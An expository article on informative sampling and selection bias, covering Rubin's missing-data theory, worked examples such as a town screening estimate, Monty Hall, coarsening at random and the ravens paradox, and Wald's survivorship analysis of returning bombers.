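# Informative Sampling and Experimental Design: How Data Collection Biases Decisions

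## How the way data are collected can change what they show

Informative sampling is sampling in which a unit's chance of selection depends on the value under study, even after accounting for everything else known about the unit. A clinic that estimates how common an illness is from its own visitors is sampling informatively, because ill people visit more often. The same problem arises in experimental design, the planning of who gets which treatment and what to measure, when the choice of treatment depends on how a patient is likely to fare. In both fields, the figures that reach a decision-maker depend on how units are sampled, how treatments are assigned, when collection stops, and what is recorded and reported. Identical figures can justify different conclusions if they were collected differently.

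Much of the general theory goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). The theory applies to sampling because a person who never entered the sample is formally a missing value.

### A town with a 20% problem

Suppose 2,000 of a town's 10,000 residents (20%) have a treatable condition. The town's health office does not know this share and wants to find it out. The 10,000 residents are the population, and the people the office tests are the sample. The unknown parameter, $\theta$, is the chance that any given resident has the condition, which in a town this size is approximately the share who have it.

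People with the condition tend to be where the testers are, so an affected resident has a 15% chance of entering the sample (the inclusion probability), compared with 5% for an unaffected resident. On average, the office then tests 300 affected people and 400 unaffected ones, so about 43% of the people tested have the condition.

An analyst who treats these 700 people as a random draw is making a naive inference, one that proceeds as if no selection had taken place. The likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown parameter, is then proportional to $\theta^{300}(1-\theta)^{400}$ and peaks at $\theta = 3/7$, or about 43%. A Bayesian analyst multiplies the likelihood by a prior, a probability distribution for what the analyst believed about $\theta$ beforehand, and rescales the result to get a posterior, the distribution for what to believe afterwards.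 Using a prior does not correct for the selection here, because with 700 observations any reasonably spread-out prior leads to a posterior centred close to 43%.

The office has to decide whether to screen everybody. Suppose screening costs £3 per resident and saves £10 for each affected person it finds, so that it pays when $\theta$ exceeds 30%. Based on the naive estimate, the office expects a net saving of about £12,900, but it loses £10,000 because it spends £30,000 and saves £20,000.

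A larger sample would not have removed the bias. If the inclusion probabilities had been 1.5% and 0.5%, the office would have expected 30 affected people among 70, and the usual 95% interval would have run from 31% to 54%. The lower end is only just above the threshold, so a cautious official might have hesitated. With 700 people, the interval runs from 39% to 47%, and the official would not hesitate. But the interval reflects only random sampling error. Testing more people reduces that error without changing the 3-to-1 ratio between the inclusion probabilities.

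### Bias in the estimate, in the belief and in the decision

People use "bias" for different faults in an example like this one. Statisticians mostly mean a property of a procedure. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, define the bias of an estimator as the difference between its average over repeated samples and the true value. By that definition, the share of affected people in the town's sample has a bias of 23 percentage points, whether or not it misleads anyone.

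A belief can be biased in the sense that the person holding it has misread the evidence. Suppose an official knows that affected people are three times as likely to enter a sample, but still takes the sample's figure of 43% as the true rate. This is selection neglect, which means drawing conclusions from the visible data without allowing for how they were selected. A colleague who knows the ratio and corrects for it can form a sound belief from the same biased figure. Someone who believes the 43% figure because they had good reason to think the sample was random is also wrong, but it seems harsh to say that they misread the evidence.

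For the town's budget, a decision is biased when it costs more than it should, which depends on the threshold as well as the estimate. If screening paid above 10%, the office would screen at either 43% or 20%, so the 23-point error would cost nothing. It would also cost nothing if the threshold were 50%, because the office would not screen at either figure. The error causes a loss only if the threshold is between 20% and 43%. Correcting for selection does not guarantee a good decision either. An office that knew the ratio but tested only seven people would correct 3 affected in 7 to 20%, and 4 in 7 to 31%, so one extra affected person would lead it to screen.

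### Getting back to 20%, or failing to

The correction is simplest in odds, the number of affected people divided by the number of unaffected people. If $r$ is the ratio of the two inclusion probabilities, selection multiplies the town's odds by $r$:

$$\text{odds in the sample} = r \times \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}.$$

The odds in the sample are 3/4. Dividing by $r = 3$ gives odds of 1/4 for the town, or one affected person to four unaffected, so $\theta$ is 20%. The same correction changes the interval from 39%–47% to 18%–22%, so a large sample is useful again once the office knows $r$.

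Often nobody knows $r$. If the office can say only that it lies between 1 and 4, then the town's odds lie between 3/4 and 3/16, and $\theta$ lies between 43% and 16%. Such a range, the set of answers compatible with the data under weak assumptions, is called bounds. Unlike a confidence interval, it does not narrow with a bigger sample of the same kind, because the sample can be used to estimate only the product of $r$ and the town's odds. Screening pays if $r$ is below 1.75 and loses money if $r$ is above it, so a modest inquiry into how people came to be tested could be worth more to the office than several hundred further tests.

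Even if the office knows nothing about $r$, it knows that at least 300 residents have the condition and at least 400 do not, so the share with the condition is between 3% and 96%.

### The general model

Rubin's framework handles all of these cases with one formula. It needs a model $f(y \mid \theta)$ for the values $y$ of everybody in the population, seen and unseen, and a model $g(s \mid y, \phi)$ for the probability that exactly the set $s$ of people ends up observed, given everybody's values. The symbol $\phi$ stands for whatever governs selection. Then

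$$P(\text{data seen} \mid \theta, \phi) = \sum_{\text{unseen } y} f(y \mid \theta)\, g(s \mid y, \phi).$$

The probability of the observed data is the probability $f$ of a full set of values multiplied by the probability $g$ of the selection given those values, summed over all possible unseen values. A naive inference leaves out $g$.

For the town, write $a$ and $b$ for the inclusion probabilities of affected and unaffected residents. Each affected person in the sample contributes $\theta a$ and each unaffected one $(1-\theta)b$. An untested resident was either affected and missed or unaffected and missed. Nobody knows which, so the two probabilities add up, to $1-\theta a-(1-\theta)b$. The full likelihood is

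$$(\theta a)^{300}\,[(1-\theta)b]^{400}\,[1-\theta a-(1-\theta)b]^{9300}.$$

The likelihood peaks where $\theta a$ is 3% and $(1-\theta)b$ is 4%. These two equations have three unknowns, so the office could not recover $\theta$ from the tests alone. Dividing the first equation by the second gives the odds formula again, with $r = a/b$.

If $a$ and $b$ are instead equal, the expression becomes $a^{700}(1-a)^{9300}$ times $\theta^{300}(1-\theta)^{400}$. The first factor does not contain $\theta$, so it cancels when the analyst compares values of $\theta$, leaving the naive likelihood. The collection process is then ignorable, meaning that an analyst can leave it out of the model without changing Bayesian or likelihood inference.

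Rubin gave two conditions that together guarantee this. First, the data must be missing at random, which means that, given the values seen, the probability of the observed pattern of seen and unseen units does not depend on the unseen values. Second, the parameter $\phi$ must be distinct from $\theta$. For likelihood inference, this means that any value of one can go with any value of the other. Bayesian inference also requires the two to be independent in the prior.

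Data can be "missing at random" even when selection is not haphazard. If the office tests old people more often than young ones, the assumption can still hold, provided the office has everybody's age on file and includes age in its model. The assumption fails in the town because a resident with the condition had an 85% chance of going untested and a resident without it had a 95% chance, so whether a resident's status is missing depends on the status itself. It fails in the same way for numeric values when the chance of inclusion depends on the value. In an example from *Non-randomly missing data is hard*, the log odds of inclusion equal the item's value, so an item with value 2 enters the sample with probability 88% and an item with value −2 with probability 12%.

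Distinctness can fail even when every resident has the same chance $a$ of testing. For example, the office might test more heavily in towns where doctors have privately warned it of a problem, so that $a$ tends to rise with $\theta$. The fact that 700 people took a test is then itself some evidence that the condition is common, and an analyst who drops the selection factor ignores that evidence.

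The analyst mostly cannot check the conditions against the data. The 700 test results fit $a = b$ with $\theta$ at 43% exactly as well as they fit $a = 3b$ with $\theta$ at 20%. Seaman and colleagues remind users that methods that assume ignorability gain their convenience by making untestable assumptions.

The formula also covers experiments. Smith and Sugden (1988), in *Sampling and Assignment Mechanisms in Experiments, Surveys and Observational Studies*, start from the response that each unit would give under each available treatment. An observer can see only one of these responses per unit, so the others are missing data, and the sum includes the mechanism that assigns treatments as well as the one that selects units. They classify a study as an experiment if the scientist controls the assignment, and as a survey if the scientist controls the selection. A doctor who gives a new drug mainly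 to the patients most likely to recover distorts the comparison of treatments, much as the health office distorted its estimate.

### When the analyst knows less than the sampler

Affected people in the town were three times as likely to enter the sample. This could be because the office drew most of its sample from a clinic register, picking 1 in 5 residents on the register and 1 in 30 of the rest, at random within each group.

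| | Residents | Tested | Affected among those tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the register | 2,200 | 440 | 280 (64%) |
| Not on the register | 7,800 | 260 | 20 (8%) |
| Whole town | 10,000 | 700 | 300 (43%) |

Selection is ignorable for the person who drew this sample, because it depended only on the register, which the sampler has in full, and the draw within each group was random. The sampler estimates that 64% of the 2,200 people in one group and 8% of the 7,800 in the other are affected. That makes about 1,400 and 600 people, or 20% of the total, and the sampler doesn't need to model the selection to get this figure.

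Now the office passes the 700 results to an outside analyst without the register. For the analyst, the same design is informative, and the naive answer is 43%. Sugden and Smith (1984) examine this situation in *Ignorable and Informative Designs in Survey Sampling Inference*. They distinguish the sampler, who always knows the design variables (the facts used to choose the sample), from the analyst, who may know only some of them. They show that a design that is ignorable when fully known can become informative when only partly known.

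How much the analyst must know depends on the question. If the office marks which of the 700 were on the register, but does not give the size of the register or the sampling rates, the analyst can correctly estimate the shares on and off the register, 64% and 8%, but cannot estimate the overall share for the town with any precision. The register might hold anywhere from 440 to 9,740 people, so the overall share could be anywhere from 10% to 62%. If the office also gave the two sampling rates, the analyst could estimate all three shares by weighting each person tested by the inverse of their chance of selection.

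Sugden and Smith end with a starker example of the same split. Each unit's response is proportional to its size, apart from noise. The analyst sees one unit, which the sampler may have picked at random, with probability proportional to size, or because it was the largest. All three rules give the same posterior for the slope linking response to size, so the analyst can ignore the rule when estimating the slope. But the rule matters a great deal for the population total, which depends on the sizes of the units left out. If the sampler picked the largest unit, all the others must be smaller.

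Small details of the design can determine whether an analyst can ignore it. Suppose a survey of firms draws separately from size bands, and the analyst learns only which band each sampled firm came from. Sugden and Smith show that the analyst can ignore the design if each band holds a number of firms fixed in advance, but not if fixed size cut-offs define the bands, because then the number of firms in each is unknown. The clinic register is like the second case. In another of their examples, the sample is the first few patients to arrive in a doctor's waiting room. The analyst can ignore the selection if they know the order of arrival, but not if they have only the arrival times of the sampled patients, because everybody outside the sample arrived later.

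It makes little sense to call a design ignorable without saying for whom and for what. According to Smith and Sugden, ignorability depends on the form of inference, the target, the population model, the mechanisms themselves and the information the analyst has about the units. Bonnéry and Sedransk (2019), in *On the definition of an informative vs. an ignorable nuisance process*, quote A. J. Scott's 1977 result that simple random sampling is the only design that is always non-informative. They also found no agreed definition of "informative" in the literature, and they object to definitions that consider only each unit's own chance of selection. If a survey picks whole villages, each with the same probability, every villager has the same chance of entering the sample. But the results are still dependent on one another, so an analyst who treats them as independent draws goes wrong.

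### Why p-values need a stronger condition

Likelihood and Bayesian inference use the data that occurred and no others. A p-value is the probability, if some hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, so anyone who calculates it must also consider results that did not occur. The collection of possible results is the reference set, and the collection process determines what belongs in it. (The long dispute over stopping rules, which decide when data collection ends, grows out of this difference.)

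Suppose somebody rolls a die twice to check whether it favours high numbers, and a faulty device records the rolls but loses every six. The device records two fives. Whether the die is fair or loaded, the probability of recording two fives is the square of its chance of landing on five, the same as with a sound device. The fault therefore does not affect the likelihood or the posterior, but it does change the p-value. With a sound device, 6 of the 36 equally likely outcomes for a fair die average five or more, so the p-value is 17%. With the faulty device, two rolls are recorded only in the 25 outcomes that contain no six, and just one of those averages five, so the p-value is 4%. An analyst who rejects hypotheses at the customary 5% level would call the die loaded with the faulty device but not with the sound one.

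For inferences of this kind, Rubin requires the data to be missing at random and also observed at random, which means that the observed pattern of missing data must be equally probable for all the values that the seen data might have taken. The die example is not observed at random, because the device could not have recorded both rolls if either had been a six. Even when Rubin's conditions hold, the resulting inferences are generally conditional on the observed pattern. The 4% above is also conditional on the pattern, since it counts only outcomes with two recorded rolls. Counting all 36 outcomes gives 3 with a recorded average of five or more, and a p-value of 8%. Seaman and colleagues recount that Little objected to conditioning on the pattern unless missingness is wholly unrelated to the data, and that Rubin disagreed.

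They also describe an exchange in which Heitjan and Diggle disagreed about an example where some values could have gone missing but none did. Heitjan called the data missing at random because his definition covered only the pattern of missing values that occurred. Diggle said they were not, because his definition covered every pattern that could have occurred, and a value's chance of being recorded depended on the value.

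Bayesian and direct-likelihood inference need only Heitjan's version of missing at random, plus distinctness. If Diggle's stronger version also holds, Seaman and colleagues show that maximum likelihood estimates and likelihood-ratio tests are the same with or without the selection factor, in repeated samples as well as in the one observed. The analyst should still take standard errors from the observed curvature of the likelihood, because the textbook alternative, which averages that curvature over hypothetical samples, is safe only when missingness is completely unrelated to the data.

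## A game-show host who opens a door

Selection can mislead a person who has only one observation, if somebody else chose that observation. The best-known example is the Monty Hall puzzle, named after a television host. A contestant faces three closed doors. A car is equally likely to be behind any of them, and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and asks whether the contestant wants to switch to door 2.

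When the host opens door 3, the contestant learns that the car is not there and also that the host chose to open that door. The naive inference, that the two remaining doors are equally likely and switching makes no difference, would be right if the contestant had learned only the first fact. What the host's choice implies depends on his protocol, the rule for what he would have done in each possible state of the world.

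### What the host would otherwise have done

Suppose the rules oblige the host to open a door that the contestant did not pick, and to show a goat. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3, and if it is behind door 3, he has to open door 2. He has a choice only if the car is behind door 1. Let $q$ be the chance that he then opens door 3. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{car behind 1} \mid \text{host opens 3}) = \frac{\frac13 q}{\frac13 q + \frac13 \times 1} = \frac{q}{1+q}.$$

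The answer depends on a habit of the host that the usual version of the puzzle leaves out. The table gives the answer for three values of $q$ and for two hosts who follow different rules.

| Host | Chance of showing a goat behind door 3 if the car is behind 1 | The same if the car is behind 2 | Probability that the car is behind 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids door 3 when he can ($q = 0$) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
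| Tosses a coin when he has a choice ($q = 1/2$) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Opens door 3 when he can ($q = 1$) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Forgetful: opens door 2 or 3 at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Hostile: opens a door only if the contestant has picked the car, and tosses a coin for which | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

With the coin-tossing host, switching doubles the contestant's chance of winning, from 1/3 to 2/3. A host who avoids door 3 whenever he can reveals where the car is when he opens it, but he opens it in only a third of games. In the rest he opens door 2, and the contestant's own door then has a probability of 1/2. Averaged over which door he opens, the contestant's door has a probability of 1/3 for every value of $q$, so always switching wins two-thirds of the time. Since $q/(1+q)$ never exceeds 1/2, switching is never the worse choice under these rules.

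The forgetful host reveals the car in a third of his games. When he happens to reveal a goat behind door 3 instead, the naive answer is correct, because he was equally likely to open that door whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2. The contestant would see the same goat with the coin-tosser, and could tell the two hosts apart only by knowing whether the host could have shown the car.

Against the hostile host, switching always loses. A contestant who is unsure whether the host is hostile or a coin-tosser should switch if the prior probability that he is hostile is below one half, and stay if it is above. This is because both hosts are equally likely to open door 3 if the car is behind door 1, but if it is behind door 2, the coin-tosser always opens door 3 and the hostile host never does.

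### Naive and sophisticated spaces

The three-prisoners puzzle has the same structure. Two of the prisoners a, b and c will die and one will live, and a does not know which. He asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, arguing that this can't affect his own chances because at least one of them must die anyway. The jailer names b. Naive inference wrongly treats a and c as equally likely to live, so a's chance of dying drops from 2/3 to 1/2. It would also drop to 1/2 if the jailer named c. But a's chance of dying before the reply must equal the average of his chances after each possible reply, weighted by how likely each reply is. That average would be 1/2, not 2/3.

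Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, trace the mistake to the set of possibilities that a is working with. The naive space contains only states of the world, here "a lives", "b lives" and "c lives". The sophisticated space contains what they call runs, each of which combines a state with what the person hears in it. The jailer will not tell a that a will die, so there are four runs:

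| Who lives | Whom the jailer names | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | $q/3$ |
| a | c | $(1-q)/3$ |
| b | c | 1/3 |
| c | b | 1/3 |

In the naive space, hearing "b" removes only the state in which b lives. In the sophisticated space, it removes both runs in which the jailer names c, including the one in which a lives. In the remaining runs, the probability that a lives is $q/(1+q)$, as for door 1. If the jailer tosses a coin when he has a choice, this is 1/3, and a was right that the answer would not affect his chances. Grünwald and Halpern stress that the distinction does not depend on one's philosophy of probability. The probabilities of the runs could be a's personal beliefs about the jailer, or frequencies recorded over many weeks of a television show.

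The sophisticated space always gives the right answer, but people often cannot build it. In the Judy Benjamin problem, a soldier is lost in a region that is half Red territory and half Blue. Her headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in a particular part of it, and then the radio fails. To build the sophisticated space, she would need a list of everything headquarters might have said and the probability of each message in each place she might be, which she could hardly have drawn up before the call.

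### Coarsening at random

In 1991, Heitjan and Rubin gave the condition under which the naive space is good enough and called it coarsening at random. A report is "coarse" if it narrows the truth down to a set of states without picking out one. Coarsening at random requires each report to be equally likely in every state compatible with it, leaving aside states that have zero probability. It extends Rubin's "missing at random" from values that are absent to values that are only partly known.

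Bayes' rule shows why this is the right condition. For any two states $w$ and $w'$ that are compatible with a report,

$$\frac{P(w \mid \text{report})}{P(w' \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(w)}{P(w')} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid w)}{P(\text{report} \mid w')}.$$

Naive inference keeps the first ratio on the right and ignores the second. The result is correct for every pair of states only if the second ratio is always 1.

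No jailer can satisfy the condition for both of his possible reports. The report "b will die" is possible if a lives or if c lives. If c lives, the jailer has to name b, so the condition requires that he also be certain to name b if a lives, which means $q = 1$. By the same argument, the condition for the report "c will die" requires $q = 0$. If $q = 1$, the naive answer of 1/2 is correct whenever the jailer names b, but when he names c, prisoner a can be sure that he will die.

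Grünwald and Halpern show that this failure is common. If there are two possible reports and some states are compatible with both, the condition fails unless those states have a total probability of 0 or 1. With three possible reports, it can hold only in four special arrangements. It is guaranteed to hold for all probabilities only if no two reports overlap, as when a questionnaire asks people for their decade of birth.

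One of the special arrangements is a variant of the game show in which the host opens a goat door before the contestant picks. If he tosses a coin to choose between the two goat doors, he opens a given door with probability 1/2 whichever of the other two hides the car. The two closed doors are then equally likely to hide the car. Any preference between the goat doors would break the condition that these probabilities be equal.

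Grünwald and Halpern also describe a procedure that generates every process satisfying the condition, and no others. Someone chooses a test at random, without regard to the true state, looks at the result, and either reports it or discards it and starts again. The chance of discarding must be the same in every state. In the variant game, the host can choose a door at random and start again if it hides the car, which happens with probability 1/3 wherever the car is. In the ordinary game, the contestant has picked door 1, so the host chooses between doors 2 and 3. He never has to start again if the car is behind door 1, but does so half the time if it is behind door 2 or 3, so the chance of discarding depends on where the car is. The forgetful host satisfies the condition because he never discards a result.

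Statisticians nevertheless use the assumption a lot, mainly for missing data and survival analysis, where some of the situations that allow it occur. In a drug trial, for instance, researchers may learn a patient's change in blood pressure exactly, or learn nothing because the patient dropped out. The assumption is that dropping out is unrelated to the change, which may well be false. Grünwald and Halpern mention a study in which physicians judged that the drug's effect on dropouts was very different from its effect on those who stayed.

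Nobody can refute the assumption from the reports alone. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved in 1997 that, whatever the frequencies of the different reports, some process that satisfies the assumption would produce them. Someone who recorded only which doors the host opened could fit the assumption to Monty Hall by supposing that the car is never behind the contestant's door. A contestant can rule that out only from knowledge of the game, such as that the car is equally likely to be behind any door.

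### Updating when nobody knows the protocol

A contestant who knows the rules but not $q$ could put a prior on it. Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Probability Updating*, instead treat the problem as a game in which a loss function scores the contestant's predictions against the truth. The quizmaster chooses the protocol to make the loss as large as possible, and the contestant chooses predictions to keep it as small as possible. For Monty Hall, the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss is 1/3 for the contestant's own door and 2/3 for the other closed one, under two standard loss functions.

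One of the two is Brier loss, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the car's door and 0 for the others). A contestant who predicts 1/3 and 2/3 has an average loss of 4/9 whatever the host's $q$. One who always predicts 1/2 and 1/2 has an average loss of 1/2. One who assumes $q = 1$ has an average loss of 1/3 if that is right, but 5/6 if $q = 0$.

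The method also works for problems with more states. Suppose somebody rolls a fair die and reports that the result is in either {1, 2, 3, 4} or {3, 4, 5, 6}. No protocol for choosing between the reports satisfies coarsening at random. After the first report, the naive answer gives each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4. Under logarithmic loss, the other loss function, the robust answer is 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4. These are the true probabilities if the reporter tosses a fair coin to choose the report whenever the roll is 3 or 4.

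The guarantee concerns average loss, so the robust answer may differ from the true probability. Against the forgetful host, the robust contestant would still say 1/3 when the true probability is 1/2, because a quizmaster who wanted to mislead would never reveal the car. Van Ommen and colleagues concede that real sources of information rarely try to be as unhelpful as possible, though they may have other interests, as when a company wants its performance to look good. The contestant also needs to know the possible reports and the initial probabilities. For some sets of reports, the two loss functions lead to different answers.

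### A black raven as evidence against "all ravens are black"

The same observation can even count for or against a claim, depending on how it was obtained. Many philosophers have held that a general statement gains support from its instances, so that a black raven supports "all ravens are black". The philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out that, oddly, a white shoe should then support the claim about ravens too, because that claim is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", and a white shoe is an instance of that.

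Good (1967), in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*, attacked the principle itself with an example that used crows instead of ravens. Suppose we know that we live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black ravens, no ravens of any other colour and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird drawn at random from all the birds in our world is a black raven. The chance of this is 100 in 1,000,100 in the first world and 1,000 in 1,001,001 in the second, about ten times as high. If the two worlds seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that all ravens are black falls from 50% to about 9%.

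If the draw is from the ravens alone, the bird is certain to be black in the all-black world and has a 1,000 in 1,001 chance of being black in the other. A black raven then supports the hypothesis by a factor of 1.001, raising its probability from 50% to about 50.02%. Good explains the difference by separating two pieces of evidence. If the bird is known to be a raven, its being black always supports the hypothesis, if only slightly. But drawing a raven from all birds can count against the hypothesis, and here it does so by a factor of ten, because ravens are more common in the world that has a white one. Under a third protocol, in which an assistant is told to find a black raven, the bird would be worthless as evidence because the assistant would bring one back in either world.

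Hempel (1967) replied in *The White Shoe* that Good had not refuted the principle. The principle concerns the sentence "c is a crow and is black" taken alone, whereas Good's evidence also includes the make-up of the two worlds and how the bird was drawn. Hempel wrote that a longer sentence containing the original one can obviously count against the hypothesis, for example if it adds that another crow is not black. This is a fair defence of the principle as he meant it, but it makes the principle of little use to anyone observing an actual bird, because they will always know or assume something about how they came to see it.

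Fitelson and Hawthorne, in *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens*, clarify the dispute by asking what background knowledge the principle assumes. It could hold relative to some possible background, our actual background, every possible background, or no background beyond logic. They think Good's example decisively refutes the "every possible background" version, but Hempel meant something close to the "no background beyond logic" version.

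Good (1968), in *The White Shoe Qua Herring Is Pink*, tried to answer Hempel on those terms. He imagined an infinitely intelligent newborn baby who knows logic and probability but nothing about the world. The baby thinks it very unlikely that ravens exist, and therefore very likely that all ravens are black, since the statement is true if there are none. If ravens do exist, they may well come in several colours, so seeing a black one should make the baby less confident that all ravens are black.

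Fitelson and Hawthorne find this unconvincing, because Good had no theory of what probabilities such a baby should have. In their view, Patrick Maher finally answered Hempel in 2004 with a counterexample based on Rudolf Carnap's theory of logical probability. They add, however, that most Bayesians today reject the idea that evidence can support a hypothesis relative to no background knowledge at all.

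## Bombers that came back

The evidence a bullet hole in a bomber provides, like that from a black raven, depends on how it came to be observed. During the Second World War, American officers could inspect the bombers that returned but not the ones that were shot down. Using the damage on this sample, which was selected by survival, to judge how dangerous a hit was or where a bomber most needed armour can lead to survivorship bias, a form of selection bias in which the failures are missing from the data. The naive inference is that bombers most need armour where the returning ones have the most holes.

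The mathematician Abraham Wald worked out a better inference around 1943. He belonged to the Statistical Research Group, a team at Columbia University that worked for the American armed forces. He set out his method in eight memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses published in 1980 as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*.

### The chance of surviving a hit

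Wald's first numerical example uses a hypothetical group of 400 bombers. Of these, 320 return with no hits, 32 with one, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. The other 20 do not return, and nobody knows how many hits they took.

Let $a_i$ be the share of all 400 planes that return with exactly $i$ hits, so $a_0 = 0.80$, $a_1 = 0.08$, $a_2 = 0.05$, $a_3 = 0.01$ and $a_4 = a_5 = 0.005$. Let $q_i$ be the chance that a plane survives its $i$-th hit, given that it survived the earlier ones. The chance of surviving $i$ hits is then $q_1 q_2 \cdots q_i$.

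Wald imagined that the enemy had fired dummy bullets, which hit a plane without harming it. Every plane would then have come home, and an inspector could have counted the hits on all 400. Let $b_i$ be the share that would have had exactly $i$ hits. With real bullets, only a fraction $q_1 \cdots q_i$ of those planes return, so

$$a_i = b_i \, q_1 q_2 \cdots q_i, \qquad \text{or} \qquad b_i = \frac{a_i}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_i}.$$

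The shares $b_0, b_1, b_2, \ldots$ must add up to 1. If only hits bring planes down, then all the planes without hits return, and $b_0 = a_0$. Putting these facts together gives Wald's basic equation:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{a_i}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_i} = 1 - a_0.$$

The right-hand side is 0.20, or 80 planes: the 60 that came back with hits and the 20 that did not come back. This is one equation with five unknowns. Wald first assumed that every hit is equally dangerous, however many the plane has already taken, which leaves a single unknown $q$:

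$$\frac{0.08}{q} + \frac{0.05}{q^2} + \frac{0.01}{q^3} + \frac{0.005}{q^4} + \frac{0.005}{q^5} = 0.20.$$

The left-hand side falls steadily as $q$ rises, so only one positive value fits, $q = 0.851$. Each hit therefore has about a 15% chance of bringing the plane down. The last two columns of the table follow from dividing the number of planes that returned by their chance of returning.

| Hits, had the bullets been dummies | Returned | Chance of returning | Estimated number sent | Estimated number lost |
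|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 85% | 37.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 72% | 27.6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 62% | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 52% | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 45% | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 60 | | 80 | 20 |

The division is the same weighting the town's health office could apply to its clinic register, except that Wald did not know the chances of selection in advance. He did know how many planes had set out, and $q$ must be the value that makes the estimated numbers add up to that total.

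The mathematician Bill Casselman found the dummy bullets a bit obscure, and his *The Legend of Abraham Wald* gives a derivation that uses only real hits. Two planes returned after five hits, so if 85.1% of planes survive a fifth hit, about 2.4 planes must have taken one. Adding the 2 planes that returned with four hits and dividing by 0.851 again gives 5.1 planes that took a fourth hit. Repeating the step gives 10.7 that took a third, 36.1 that took a second and 80 that took a first, which is the right total. By this count, about 12 of the 20 lost planes fell to their first hit, 5 to their second and 3 to a later one.

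A fleet's loss rate is a poor measure of how well its planes withstand hits. In Wald's second example, 70% of the planes are hit at least once and 20% fail to return, compared with 20% and 5% in the first. The second fleet loses more planes because it takes more hits, as the chance of surviving a hit is almost the same, at 0.87.

### What the answer depends on

The figure of 0.851 depends on the assumptions that all losses come from hits and that all hits are equally dangerous. If engine failure had brought down 10 of the 20 lost planes before they took a hit, the right side of the equation would be 0.175 and $q$ would be about 0.915. Casselman notes that all the lost planes could in principle have run out of fuel, in which case hits would be harmless.

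Casselman thinks the assumption that every hit is equally dangerous is not far from the truth. An analyst could not confirm this from the 400 planes, however, because other assumptions fit the numbers just as exactly and give very different answers. For example, if the first four hits were harmless and a fifth brought down all 20 lost planes, then 22 planes took five hits and 2 returned. The chance of surviving five hits would then be 9%, rather than the 45% implied by equal danger.

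Wald then assumed only that later hits are no less dangerous than earlier ones, or $q_1 \geq q_2 \geq \cdots \geq q_5$, as one would expect if damage weakens a plane. The basic equation still holds, but many sets of values satisfy it, and he calculated the lowest chance of survival that any of them allows.

| Hits | Chance of surviving them if all hits are equally dangerous | Lowest chance if later hits are no less dangerous |
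|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 72% | 72% |
| 3 | 62% | 52% |
| 4 | 52% | 28% |
| 5 | 45% | 9% |

The lower limit on the chance of surviving a single hit equals the original estimate. If later hits are more dangerous than the first, they account for more of the losses, so the first hit accounts for fewer. The chance of losing a plane to its first hit is therefore at most 15%, without assuming that all hits are equally dangerous. The two columns diverge quickly as the number of hits rises. The upper limits are not very informative, since any number of hits up to four could be harmless, but the chance of surviving five is at most the 45% in the middle column.

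In *Gone with the Planes*, Fe (2022) regards these bounds as a forerunner of partial identification, the economist Charles Manski's work on bounds in general.

Knowing more about how planes weaken narrows the range. In another invented example, Wald supposed that the chance of surviving each hit is between 80% and 90% of the chance of surviving the previous one. The chance of surviving three hits then lies between 43% and 48%, and the chance of surviving five between 9% and 15%.

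All of these calculations ignore sampling error. Wald allowed for it in an example with 500 planes, in nearly the same proportions as the 400, and got a 95% confidence interval for $q$ of 0.80 to 0.91. That interval doesn't reflect any doubt about the assumption that hits are equally dangerous.

### Where the hits fell

To decide where to put armour, an officer needs to know how dangerous a hit is to each part of the plane. Wald took up this question in his fifth memorandum, using a new set of 400 hypothetical planes. Of these, 41 fail to return, and the 359 that return have 202 hits between them. The basic equation gives a 0.850 chance of surviving a hit anywhere on the plane.

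Let $\gamma_k$ be the chance that a hit lands on part $k$, let $q_k$ be the chance that the plane survives such a hit, and let $\delta_k$ be the share of the hits on returning planes that are on that part. Assuming again that earlier hits make no difference, Bayes' rule gives

$$\delta_k = \frac{\gamma_k \, q_k}{q}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q_k = \frac{\delta_k}{\gamma_k} \, q.$$

If a part's share of the holes in returning planes is smaller than its share of all hits, a hit there must be more dangerous than average. Wald estimated the share of all hits, $\gamma_k$, by assuming that hits land on each part in proportion to the area it presents to enemy fire. Engines make up 35 of the 130 square feet, or 27%, but have only 39 of the 202 holes, or 19%. The average chance of surviving a hit is 0.850, so the chance of surviving a hit to the engines is $(0.193/0.269) \times 0.850$, or 61%.

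| Part | Share of area | Holes on returning planes | Holes expected if all parts were equally dangerous | Chance that a hit brings the plane down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 39 | 54 | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 78 | 70 | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 31 | 31 | 15% |
| Other parts | 23% | 54 | 47 | 2% |

The naive inference is to armour the fuselage, which has twice as many holes as the engines. Counting holes per square foot is also misleading, because it ranks the other parts first, then the fuselage, the fuel system and the engines, the exact reverse of their order of danger. Under Wald's assumptions the order is always reversed, because $q_k$, the chance that a plane survives a hit to part $k$, is proportional to the density of holes on the survivors. About 70% of the hits that bring down a plane are to the engines. Whether armour belongs there also depends on its weight and on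 whether it would stop a shell, which the example doesn't cover.

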